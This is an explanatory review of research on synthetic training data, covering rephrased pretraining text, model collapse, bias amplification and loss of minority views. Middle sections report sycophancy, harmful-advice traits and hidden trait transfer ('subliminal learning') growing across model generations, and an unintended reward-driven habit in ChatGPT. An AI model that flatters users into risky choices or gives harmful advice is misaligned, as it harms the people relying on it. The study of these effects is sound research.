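Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and on up to 200 billion tokens, and measured their loss on varied English text, including books, articles and Wikipedia. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text.

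They also tried ten shares of synthetic data between 0 and 100%. For rephrased text, the best share settled at about 30%. For synthetic textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose in larger ones, but generally stayed below the best share for rephrased text.

The test text was mostly human, so a lower loss means that adding synthetic data reduced text drift in this case, bringing the models statistically closer to human writing. But part of the improvement may have come from cleaning up the unfiltered web text, and better filtering might have achieved some of the same gain without rewriting.

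Training on the synthetic text improved predictions of human text, even though the synthetic text used a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web text and its word frequencies were further from those in the test data. Training data can evidently be more useful for this task without resembling human text more closely.

Kang and colleagues compare their textbook results to model collapse, but the comparison only partly fits. A mix with one third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens. They also trained for only one generation, so their experiments couldn't show whether losses build up across generations.

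Larger experiments give broadly similar shares. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), training used about a trillion tokens. The best amount of synthetic data was 125 billion tokens (roughly 12.5%) for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 250 billion (roughly 25%) for one with 6 billion. But 250 billion was the largest amount tested with the larger model, so its optimum could be higher.

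Roberts and colleagues went up to 22 billion parameters. They first trained many smaller models and fitted an equation that predicts the loss L:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E(R) + F(R, D, T)$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, R the rewritten share and T the number of different human tokens available. The first two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. F is a penalty for repeating the same human text, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data.

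In the formula from Dohmatob and colleagues, the term that remains can only rise as the synthetic share grows. In this formula, part of E rises as human text becomes scarcer, while another part falls as the rewrites cover material that the human sample lacks. The best synthetic share can therefore be between zero and 100%.

The compute used for rewriting also matters. Producing a rewritten token takes about 4 arithmetic operations for each parameter of the rewriter, while training on a token takes about 6 for each parameter of the learner. If the two models are the same size, rewriting adds two thirds to the compute needed to train on that text. With SmolLM2 as the rewriter and a learner of 22 billion parameters, it adds about 5%. This helps explain why the best share for general text rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest.

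To test that forecast, they trained four large models on data that was 0%, 32%, 50% or 100% rewritten. The 32% model had the lowest average loss across 16 collections of text and code. It beat SmolLM2 on 10 of them with about a tenth of the training computation.

The same model had a lower loss than the model trained without rewrites on 14 of the 16 collections. These included posts from Twitter and 4chan, which are very different from the educational pages that made up the human data. So synthetic data can also help a model with kinds of human writing that the developers' selection largely excludes. The loss is an average, so it doesn't show how well either model handles the rarest posts.

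The best share of synthetic data depends on the task. According to the fitted equation, it levels off at 77% for question answering but reaches 100% for code and mathematics. A developer who cares mostly about those two subjects would have a reason to use no original web pages.

### How these pipelines differ from a replace loop

| Source of training text | Original human text in the mix | Human text in the prompt | Selection | Generator stronger than the learner |
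|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory replace loop | None | Sometimes | Usually none | No |
| Rephrasing | Usually half or more | A whole page | Mainly of source pages | Often, but not always |
| Textbook-style generation | Varies | Keywords or an outline | Light filtering | Often |
| Distillation | Varies | Varies | Varies | Yes |
| Checked reasoning traces | Varies | Usually a problem | By correct answer | Not necessarily |

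The evidence is clearest for keeping human data in the training mix. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, mixing web text with any of the three types of synthetic data worked much better than using that type alone. Roberts and colleagues also got a lower average loss when rewrites made up 32% of the data than when they used only rewrites.

Selecting the best pages to rewrite may matter less than one would expect. Niklaus and colleagues found that the quality of the pages they rewrote had little effect as long as the original text in the training mix was good. This finding applies to the input to a rewriter, so it doesn't mean that developers can skip checking the answers in reasoning traces.

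A generator also doesn't need to be very large. In Kang and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter rewriter produced better data than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter rewriter did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse. When Niklaus and colleagues used Gemma 3 to generate word problems, the 1-billion-parameter version scored 15.3 and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 14.8.

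The model that generates synthetic data may not need to be stronger than the model that learns from it. Roberts and colleagues trained a model on 5 billion tokens of human text and had it rewrite that text. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat the best model trained on the originals alone.

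Both models drew on the same 5 billion tokens, so the rewriter could not add outside knowledge. The rewrites probably helped by presenting the same material in new ways. At 3 billion parameters, training on the original text alone began to make the model worse after three passes.

That experiment is close to self-training, yet it improved the model. Unlike a replace loop, it kept the originals in the training data and included a human-written page in every prompt. It also covered only one round of rewriting. If each new model rewrote its predecessor's rewrites, small mistakes could add up over several rounds, which a one-round experiment can't test.

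Pretraining with rephrased text resembles an accumulate loop, in which synthetic data is added to human data, but the synthetic text is tied unusually closely to human writing. Pretraining on rewrites alone would be closer to a replace loop, in which new synthetic data replaces the earlier data, if each model rewrote the previous model's output. Repeated fine-tuning on a model's own output is also closer to a replace loop.

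### Collapse in deployed models

The best-known demonstrations of model collapse come from laboratory training loops, not products. In October 2025, Kang and colleagues wrote that large-scale evidence of collapse in practical pretraining remained limited, especially when the training data still included a lot of natural data. Dolezal and colleagues argue that the amount of AI text online has turned collapse from a theoretical risk into an empirical concern, but they measured web pages, not the models trained on them.

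The lack of documented cases of model collapse in deployed models is only weak evidence that there are none. To look for one, outsiders would need to know how much of a model's training data was synthetic, which models generated it, what the prompts contained and what the filters removed. They would also need this information for earlier generations of models, because a single synthetic dataset can reveal little about the effects of repeatedly training models on earlier models' output.

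Even if developers fully disclosed their use of synthetic data, its effects would be hard to isolate, because a new commercial model often also differs from its predecessor in size, amount of data and post-training. The new model could do better on every benchmark and still have lost rare facts, or have improved less than it would have with more human text. Dohmatob and colleagues would count the second outcome as collapse, but detecting it would require training a comparable model on human data alone. Repetitive phrasing in a chatbot, on the other hand, might come from preference optimisation rather than synthetic pretraining data.

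Even developers may not know what share of their own web data is synthetic. Two research teams ran the same free detector on English pages from the same archive, collected a few weeks apart. One team estimated a synthetic share of 10%, and the other estimated 33%.

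## Whether traits fade, persist or grow across generations

Test loss can miss a change in a model's behaviour. Researchers can check whether a trait such as flattery grows across generations by implanting it in one model, training a chain of successors on earlier models' output and measuring the trait in each.

### Seven implanted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, did this with seven traits. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Their "misalignment" trait was a habit of giving harmful advice, such as telling someone to put a whole bonus into one start-up. The others were misanthropy, hopelessness, sycophancy (praise for whatever the user plans), "lucky" (superstitious optimism), "bliss" (a mystical, effusive tone) and "NVIDIA bear" (a low opinion of the chipmaker's shares).

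The researchers first fine-tuned an ordinary model on a small set of model-written examples of one trait to produce the seed model. The seed model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the ordinary model on those answers. That copy wrote the next dataset, and so on. In this replace loop, every generation started from the same ordinary model, so only the data could carry the trait forward.

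GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, read each model's answers to 12 test questions per trait and scored them from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if

$$s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}}) \ge 15 \quad \text{for some } j \ge 4$$

where s is the trait score and M with the subscript j is the model after j cycles. They chose 15 points to stay above the random variation in the scores.

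In the question-and-answer experiments, most traits faded or stayed level. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, the lucky trait grew, but with 26 seed examples it dropped to almost nothing by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets made traits last longer but did not make them grow. The bliss trait stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, and in a longer test it persisted for at least 20 cycles.

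In another set of experiments, closer to web text, the models wrote free-form documents from neutral openings, such as a line about a teenager winning a science competition. Out of 270 runs with three traits and four models, 12 (about 4%) showed amplification: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA bear and two for misalignment. That rate depends on which settings the researchers tried, so it doesn't estimate how often a developer would see a trait grow.

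Roe and colleagues also repeated selected question-and-answer runs with new random numbers. Amplification occurred in 43 of 170 repeats when they kept the original seed model, but in only one of 170 when they retrained it as well. The second result may exaggerate how fragile amplification is, because some retrained seed models never properly acquired the trait and had little to pass on. Amplification also varied widely by trait. With the original seed model, "hopelessness" grew in 20 of 30 repeats of the standard loop, while "lucky" grew in none of 20.

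### Continued preference training

Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. In each cycle, the chosen answers came from the previous model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always preferred the newer style. Roe and colleagues either kept training the same weights from cycle to cycle or restarted from the initial model each time.

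When training continued with the same weights, the bliss and lucky traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment hardly at all. With restarts, scores mostly stayed level. The main exception was training with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where scores grew but stopped growing after the second cycle.

Roe and colleagues found sustained growth in traits across many settings only when they both carried the weights forward and included a preference for newer answers. When they carried the weights forward without any preference pairs, by repeatedly training one model on its own documents, they found no significant amplification.

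The mathematics of DPO helps explain why restarting made a difference, but also suggests a limit to the protection. With unlimited data and perfect training, the model of cycle j would be

$$\pi_j(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the initial model, and the reference model, π_ref, is whichever model the cycle starts from. The fraction is large for answers more typical of the previous model than of the initial one. A smaller β lets training move the model further from the reference.

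Suppose answers are either superstitious or plain, and the seed model has doubled the odds of a superstitious one. At a β of 0.4, the highest value in the experiments, the exponent is 2.5. Even with restarts, perfect training would raise the odds to about 5.7 times their initial value after one cycle and 76 times after two.

The actual training stopped far short of this, because a typical cycle used 40 to 160 pairs, each only once. Such a short cycle moves a model only slightly from its starting point. These small moves add up when each cycle continues from the last, but a model that restarts makes roughly the same small move every time. Restarting might therefore protect less if each cycle were much longer, although scores stayed mostly level in one test with 600 pairs.

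Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. They consider sycophancy a likely candidate to grow in real products, because users may consistently prefer agreeable answers. But their simulated users always chose the newest model's answers, while real users might object once a trait became extreme.

### What happens to coherence

When a trait grew through ordinary fine-tuning, the text usually got worse. One model scored close to the maximum for luckiness, but its answers were mostly rows of emojis. A model with amplified misalignment wrote short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues regard this loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, since nobody would want to use such a model.

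The deterrent doesn't always work. Under continued DPO, coherence scores stayed fairly high in most runs while the traits grew, although in one bliss example the sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle. In some sycophancy fine-tuning runs, the models remained fluent on the surface while praising people for maxing out their credit cards or stopping their medication. The praise became formulaic, but a user who wanted encouragement might not notice.

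The DPO runs also show that a trait can grow without a loss of diversity. Roe and colleagues estimated the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible choices a model has for each next token. In the lucky runs, the branching factor initially rose with the trait, and it fell sharply only in the runs where coherence did too. A developer watching for narrower output would have missed the trait's early growth.

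All these experiments used small datasets and prompts that were single questions or document openings. The models came from only two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3, though the largest had 70 billion parameters. Results from fine-tuning on a thousand answers may not hold for pretraining on trillions of tokens. The researchers also added the traits shortly before each chain began, so a tendency from a model's original training might behave differently.

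### A political lean in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a tendency that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, already had. They used it to continue passages from 1,518 US political news articles, split equally among left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist outlets. A classifier labelled 46.8% of the resulting articles right-leaning and 47.9% centrist.

Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. In a replace loop, that share reached 67.6% by the sixth generation and then stabilised. The centrist share stayed near 35%, so left-leaning articles almost disappeared. In one example, the original article used "undocumented immigrants", but the models' versions consistently used "illegal immigrants". By the fourth generation, an article about Donald Trump's political dilemma over immigration had turned into praise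 of his character.

Keeping human data reduced the rightward lean. The right-leaning share was 41.9% in the tenth generation when a random 10% of the original articles went into every generation, and 42.7% in an accumulate loop. Both figures are lower than GPT-2's share before any fine-tuning, but well above the one-third share in the human articles.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 only on centrist articles. Even though they kept 10% of these articles in every generation, the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. In an early version of the study, they concluded that keeping human data controlled both bias and collapse. In the version published in December 2025, they conclude that bias can grow even when collapse is controlled.

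The centrist experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. Every human article in it came from a centrist outlet, so a model that produced more centrist articles was moving closer to its human data. The experiment does show that human data can keep a model's bias close to their own, as well as protect it from other biases.

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the network for separate causes of the political lean and the change in text quality. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that changed along with the political lean, and 1,033 had weights that changed along with text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons. Unrelated groups would share about 364 by chance, so the result is consistent with separate causes but doesn't prove them.

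Deterministic generation may have contributed to the growing lean, because it can turn a slight preference into a consistent one, much as beam search favours common wording. Without human data, the output was largely incoherent by the tenth generation, and a classifier trained on real news may misjudge such text. However, the rise to 53.7% came before any training on synthetic text, so that training cannot have caused all of the lean.

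### Where a chain of learners ends up

Cognitive scientists studied chains of this kind before modern language models. In iterated learning, each person learns a language from what the previous learner said, then produces utterances for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, 2007) worked out what such a chain would converge to if the learners used Bayesian inference.

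Each learner starts with a prior P(h), which gives the probability of every hypothesis h before seeing any data. After seeing data d, the learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

The learner then picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner. If one generation's hypotheses follow the prior, the next generation's will too:

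$$\sum_d P(h \mid d) \sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h') = \sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h)$$

Griffiths and Kalish show that the chain converges to the prior wherever it starts, provided it can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other. The result also requires all learners to have the same prior and know how hypotheses produce data. The first dataset's influence fades because only one learner sees it, while the prior affects every generation.

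For example, suppose each learner becomes either a superstitious writer or a plain one, and the prior probability of superstition is 10%. A superstitious writer mentions luck in 80% of texts and a plain writer in 20%. If the first writer is superstitious and each learner sees a single text, the chance that the next writer is superstitious is 25%. It falls to 13% in the following generation and to about 10% in the one after. If each learner sees ten texts instead, the trait is much easier to recognise, and the chance is still about 50% after ten generations.

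When every generation restarts from the same model, that model acts as the prior. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make this comparison in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, but describe it as a structural correspondence, not an exact equivalence. If the comparison holds, an implanted trait that the starting model rarely shows should fade with small datasets and last longer with large ones, which fits the main pattern in Roe and colleagues' experiments.

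The same theory predicts that a trait will grow if the prior favours it more than the current data do. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, applied iterated learning to successive language models and concluded that repeated self-training strengthens the biases in the models' prior. This is consistent with implanted traits fading, because in both cases the chain moves towards the prior.

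However, the theory doesn't explain why GPT-2's right-leaning share rose well past its starting level of 46.8%, since a chain that converged to the prior would have settled near that level. Griffiths and Kalish note that the result is more complicated when learners always adopt the most probable hypothesis. In the superstition example with one text, such a learner would always become a plain writer, because even a mention of luck raises the probability of superstition only to 31%. A 90% prior for plain writing would therefore become a certainty. Training a neural network usually means searching for one set of weights that fits the data well, so it may exaggerate biases in a similar way.

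Neural networks also make errors that an ideal learner would not. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that ignoring this difference could turn iterated learning into a degenerative process such as model collapse. The rows of lucky emojis look more like such degeneration than a return to the starting model.

Guo, Wu and Yiu tested longer chains with much more data, using two seven-billion-parameter models and 50,000 passages per generation. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Starting from ordinary text, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Starting from artificially regular text, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The similar endpoints are consistent with the idea that the starting text's influence fades over generations. But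 because the score rose at first, a test of only three generations would have suggested the wrong long-term direction.

A model that converges to its starting model does not necessarily converge to the human distribution. In the question-and-answer experiments, Roe and colleagues restarted from models that had already been post-trained, so a fading trait brought each new model back towards an existing AI assistant. If that assistant was already sycophantic, restarting would preserve its sycophancy. The theory's assumptions do not hold for continued DPO, because each generation starts with different weights and trains against the initial model's answers.

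### Traits in apparently unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through training data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Removing every example of an unwanted trait from a model's output may therefore not be enough to keep the trait out of a successor trained on that output.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student answers "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal, although it never saw the instruction about cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably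 in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in the openly available Qwen2.5-7B.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends on a fine-tuning method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a correction to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

A and B are two small matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits its complexity. The student therefore has to imitate the teacher's numbers with a restricted set of changes, some of which may also affect its preference for animals.

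In tests on Qwen, student models picked up a teacher's preference only weakly at very low and very high LoRA ranks, and not at all when all the weights were fine-tuned. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect also depended on the prompt. A student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but always in less than 2% with Qwen's usual prompt.

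If these results hold more widely, traits are unlikely to spread through pretraining by subliminal learning, because pretraining normally adjusts all of a model's weights. But the title claims more than the experiments can establish. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't test their explanation on the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect. LoRA is also common, and Roe and colleagues used it in their experiments.

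### The goblins in ChatGPT

Commercial models can also pass on habits that are easy to see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't say how common the words were before.

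After GPT-5.4 appeared, OpenAI found that many of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were in responses to users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", making the word about 78 times as common per response as it was elsewhere. Its instructions called for playful language, which partly explained the difference.

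The main cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning. When the company compared answers to the same problems with and without the creature words, the reward tended to favour the answers with them in 76.2% of the datasets. Nobody had intended to reward goblins, but they were common in answers that scored well.

The habit then spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also found many examples containing these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes creature words more common, the model's outputs enter the fine-tuning data, and training on them makes the words more common still.

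The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* likewise describes a feedback loop. OpenAI doesn't call it model collapse, although models trained on model output and a fault appeared to grow from one version to the next. Its account differs from model collapse because a reward made a rare word more common, whereas finite sampling tends to eliminate rare words. OpenAI also reports no general loss of quality and notes that the habit didn't show up as falling test scores. The case is closer to drift directed by selection, with reused outputs as a possible second cause.

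It is unclear how much the reused outputs contributed. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The habit may have passed through the fine-tuning data, but the faulty reward may still have had some influence, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause. The company reports no experiment that separates the two effects.

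OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention the creatures. The filter would have caught words such as "raccoon" and "pigeon", which had also become habits. A tendency such as excessive agreement would be much harder to search for because it has no distinctive words.

### How present behaviour might last

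Some influences on future models depend more on people than on training data. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models may strongly influence much more capable future models. Developers describe the behaviour they want in documents called model specifications, which they usually write for the near future. OpenAI intends its specification to apply up to three months ahead.

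Forethought uses the term "direct inertia" for the transfer of behaviour from one model to another through training data. This could happen through reasoning traces that developers have checked and chosen for their correct answers. One objection is that correct answers should have little to do with values. Forethought replies that in some experiments a student model acquired its teacher's intentions or sentiments even after filters had removed obvious examples of them. It also draws on the persona selection model to argue that training on an earlier model's text teaches a new model to be the same kind of character. Web writing about earlier models could have a similar influence.

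Companies may also keep old behaviour because changing it is hard and risky. A new specification would need agreement from legal, technical and safety teams, and it could cause problems that the old one had avoided over billions of conversations. Users grow attached to a model's manner, as OpenAI discovered when it tried to withdraw GPT-4o. Other companies build software that assumes a model will refuse certain requests. If the public comes to expect political impartiality from AI systems, a company or government that tried to remove it would face more opposition.

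Forethought thinks these pressures could matter most if AI systems began to improve their successors very quickly. People under pressure might keep a specification written for a much weaker system because it seemed the safe choice. Forethought suggests preparing alternative specifications, training data and tests in advance. It acknowledges that people disagree about how likely such rapid progress is, and that AI assistance might make specifications easier to rewrite.

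Forethought is also unsure how strong direct inertia is. Developers can probably correct an obvious, narrow behaviour by training on examples of the opposite. Forethought expects broad attitudes and goals to be harder to change quickly, but it does not measure how much harder. The strength of public expectations is also uncertain and may depend on how many companies can still train leading models. Users and software developers can only become attached to behaviour they have already encountered, and the most important uses of AI may not have begun.

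## Loss of minority views and variety of opinion

Suppose a model answers a question about what adult children owe their ageing parents. It gives one common view in 60% of its replies and each of 40 rarer views in 1%. In a replace loop with 100 texts per generation, each rare view has the same chance of disappearing as Cornish did, so the first round of sampling eliminates about 15 of them. After ten rounds, about 34 are gone. The common view still averages 60% across repeated runs, so someone who checked only the model's usual advice would find no value drift.

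The loss matters because people disagree about subjects such as family duty and religion for reasons that more information wouldn't remove, so one typical answer can't represent all their views. A view may also be rare in the training text even though millions of people hold it, because they seldom write online. Sampling depends only on frequency in the text, so it can remove a widely held view as easily as an eccentric one.

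Some minority views also become common later. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that language models tend to keep older, dominant viewpoints in circulation, while new terms, norms and movements have trouble entering it.

### Groups that vanish from generated images

*Data Feedback Loops*, by Taori and Hashimoto, analysed how biases grow when a model's outputs become training data. *Fairness Feedback Loops*, by Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), built on that work by tracking minority groups over up to 40 generations of models. The study used images of digits whose colour marked group membership, and two collections of face photographs.

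In one set of experiments, a fixed generator supplied the images, and each new classifier learned from the previous classifier's labels for them. In another, the generators changed too, each training on images from the one before.

With chained generators, the minority gender group's share eventually fell to 0% on the CelebA face collection. On FairFace, the other face collection, the groups stayed balanced even as the images deteriorated. Results also differed between the two sets of digits. One drifted towards a shape like an 8, with both colour groups still well represented, while in the other a single combination of group and label grew to 60% of the output. When only chance is at work, minority groups are the most likely to lose representation. Once a model's own errors accumulate, the outcome also depends on what the damaged images resemble.

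Fresh human data might not fully solve this, because members of a group may stop using a service that works badly for them, and the next batch of human data then contains less from them. Wyllie and colleagues simulated this by letting a classifier's predictions determine which real images entered the next training set. Real images still slowed the decline a great deal.

A proposed remedy, called STAR, balances each training batch as evenly as possible across every combination of group and label. For a batch of 100, it draws 125 candidates, sorts them with a classifier and fills a quota for each category as far as possible. It fills any remaining places at random. If a category makes up 4% of the output, 125 candidates will include about five examples of it, so its share of the batch can rise only to about 5%, however large its quota, and a category that has already vanished cannot be restored.

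STAR often improved the balance between groups, but it didn't achieve equal representation in CelebA. In FairFace, the generators produced too few images of the smallest groups for STAR to use. Resampling can also backfire, because repeatedly selected minority images go through more rounds of mislabelling and copying.

Applying the method to opinions would be harder still, because someone would have to decide which views deserve a quota and how large each quota should be. Wyllie and colleagues used equal shares for convenience and warn that no mixture of groups is neutrally or objectively the best.

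### Languages and stereotypes in text

Jarvis and colleagues expect communities with little text online to suffer most from model collapse. Generated text can easily exceed a small body of human writing, and an automatic filter may reject real but unusual language as machine-generated or low-quality. A model's ability in a language with little data also depends on what it has learned from languages with more data, and repeated training may erode that ability first.

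The article also includes a calculation based on Dohmatob and colleagues' linear model. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as much data if all of it is human, but a hundred times as much if a tenth of it is synthetic. A large company might be able to collect that much data, but a small language community probably couldn't. The exact figures depend on an assumed quality for the synthetic data, and the article argues about risks rather than measuring the decline of any particular language.

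Experiments on text have mostly used small models. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) reports that repeated self-training reduced the structural richness of text generated by five such models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) examines stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. In the main version of the loop, the model completed each biography from its first 30 tokens, and the researchers continued training the same model on the results. They tested the model by showing it real biographies and having it choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician.

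For each profession c, they compared how often the model recognised men and women who really did that job:

$$\mathrm{EO}_c = \mathrm{TPR}_{c,\text{men}} - \mathrm{TPR}_{c,\text{women}}$$

TPR is the share of correct answers. The overall gap is the average of the squared differences, so a few badly skewed professions can raise it a lot. The gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds, although humans wrote nearly half the text in each synthetic biography. The model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors, which disadvantaged people in less typical combinations of gender and profession.

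Proskurina and colleagues conclude that this kind of bias appears before the usual signs of collapse. The first-round results support this conclusion, because the gap had already grown to 15.8 while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had barely changed. The two problems later overlapped, and by the fifth round the MMLU score had fallen from 42 to 32. The researchers also cite falling perplexity as a sign that the model still looked healthy, but they measured it on each round's own training data, and a model can get better at predicting synthetic biographies while getting worse at predicting human ones.

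In another version, the model was given three human examples and wrote whole biographies. The gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but returned to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model scored no better than chance on MMLU, so the smaller gap may reflect a general loss of ability.

Neither Proskurina's experiment nor Wyllie's tracked moral or political opinions. The GPT-2 experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer, since left-leaning articles almost disappeared from the model's output, but the model already leaned right at the start.

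### Narrowing that needs no loop

A model can also lose variety in a single round of post-training. Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback produced much less varied outputs than ordinary fine-tuning, although it helped models handle unfamiliar inputs. In 2024, Sonia Murthy, Tomer Ullman and Jennifer Hu treated each model as a population of simulated individuals and compared its range of concepts with that of real people. No model matched human variety, and preference-trained models generally showed less variety than models with only instruction fine-tuning.

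Different companies' models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each model answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times, using requests that people had sent to chatbots. They scored each pair of answers for similarity in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced identical mottos for a self-help page.

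It's hard to tell how bad these numbers are without a baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but that baseline is too low because two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas. Half of those pairs scored above roughly 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the excess similarity remains under this stricter comparison.

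Schaeffer and colleagues also reexamined the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. They dispute the original description of two main clusters, because many other comparisons appeared in small numbers, but they don't dispute the concentration. They also found that time was among the least varied of 12 topics. Neither study collected answers from people, who might have been almost as repetitive, since "time is a river" is an old cliché.

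If models are unusually alike, training on model output could still be part of the reason. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with synthetic text as possible causes, but companies don't publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check.

The researchers also collected ratings from 25 people for each example and found that reward models and models used as judges matched human ratings less well where people's tastes differed. A developer who uses either kind of model to pick training data may discard answers that a sizeable minority would have preferred.

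### A loop that runs through people

The printing press only copied what people had written, whereas language models produce new text. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) cites this difference as a reason to study how models affect culture. People read a model's output, adopt some of its ideas or wording, and write text that later models learn from. *Technohybridism* (2026) notes that this social loop can have consequences even if nobody retrains a model. It also notes that people or institutions filter what persists in the loop.

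Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model the loop as a group of people and one AI system trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and also listens to the AI, which learns only from the people. If there are N agents in total, the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁ and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, the group settles permanently on a false answer when

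$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Suppose there are 100 people and both trust weights are 0.1. Each person gets back 1% of the whole group's confidence, so the group gets back exactly as much as it put in. People treat this returned confidence as independent evidence, although it comes from their own beliefs. If trust is slightly higher, each round returns more confidence than the last. New observations arrive at a steady rate and can't keep up with this growth, so early mistakes become permanent.

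The condition looks easy to meet with millions of users only if the weights stay the same as the group grows. If the AI simply averaged its users, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would become λ₂ > 1, meaning people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking works against lock-in. Their theorem also assumes a correct answer, which many questions about values may not have.

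They then used GPT-4.1-Nano, an OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people and the authority those people consulted. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Because one model played every part, its tendencies may account for some of the agreement.

Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's GPT models, collected through one site. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three switches to a new model version. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically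 significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know why the changes occurred. People may have used the newer versions for different tasks, and what someone types into a chatbot isn't a full record of what they believe.

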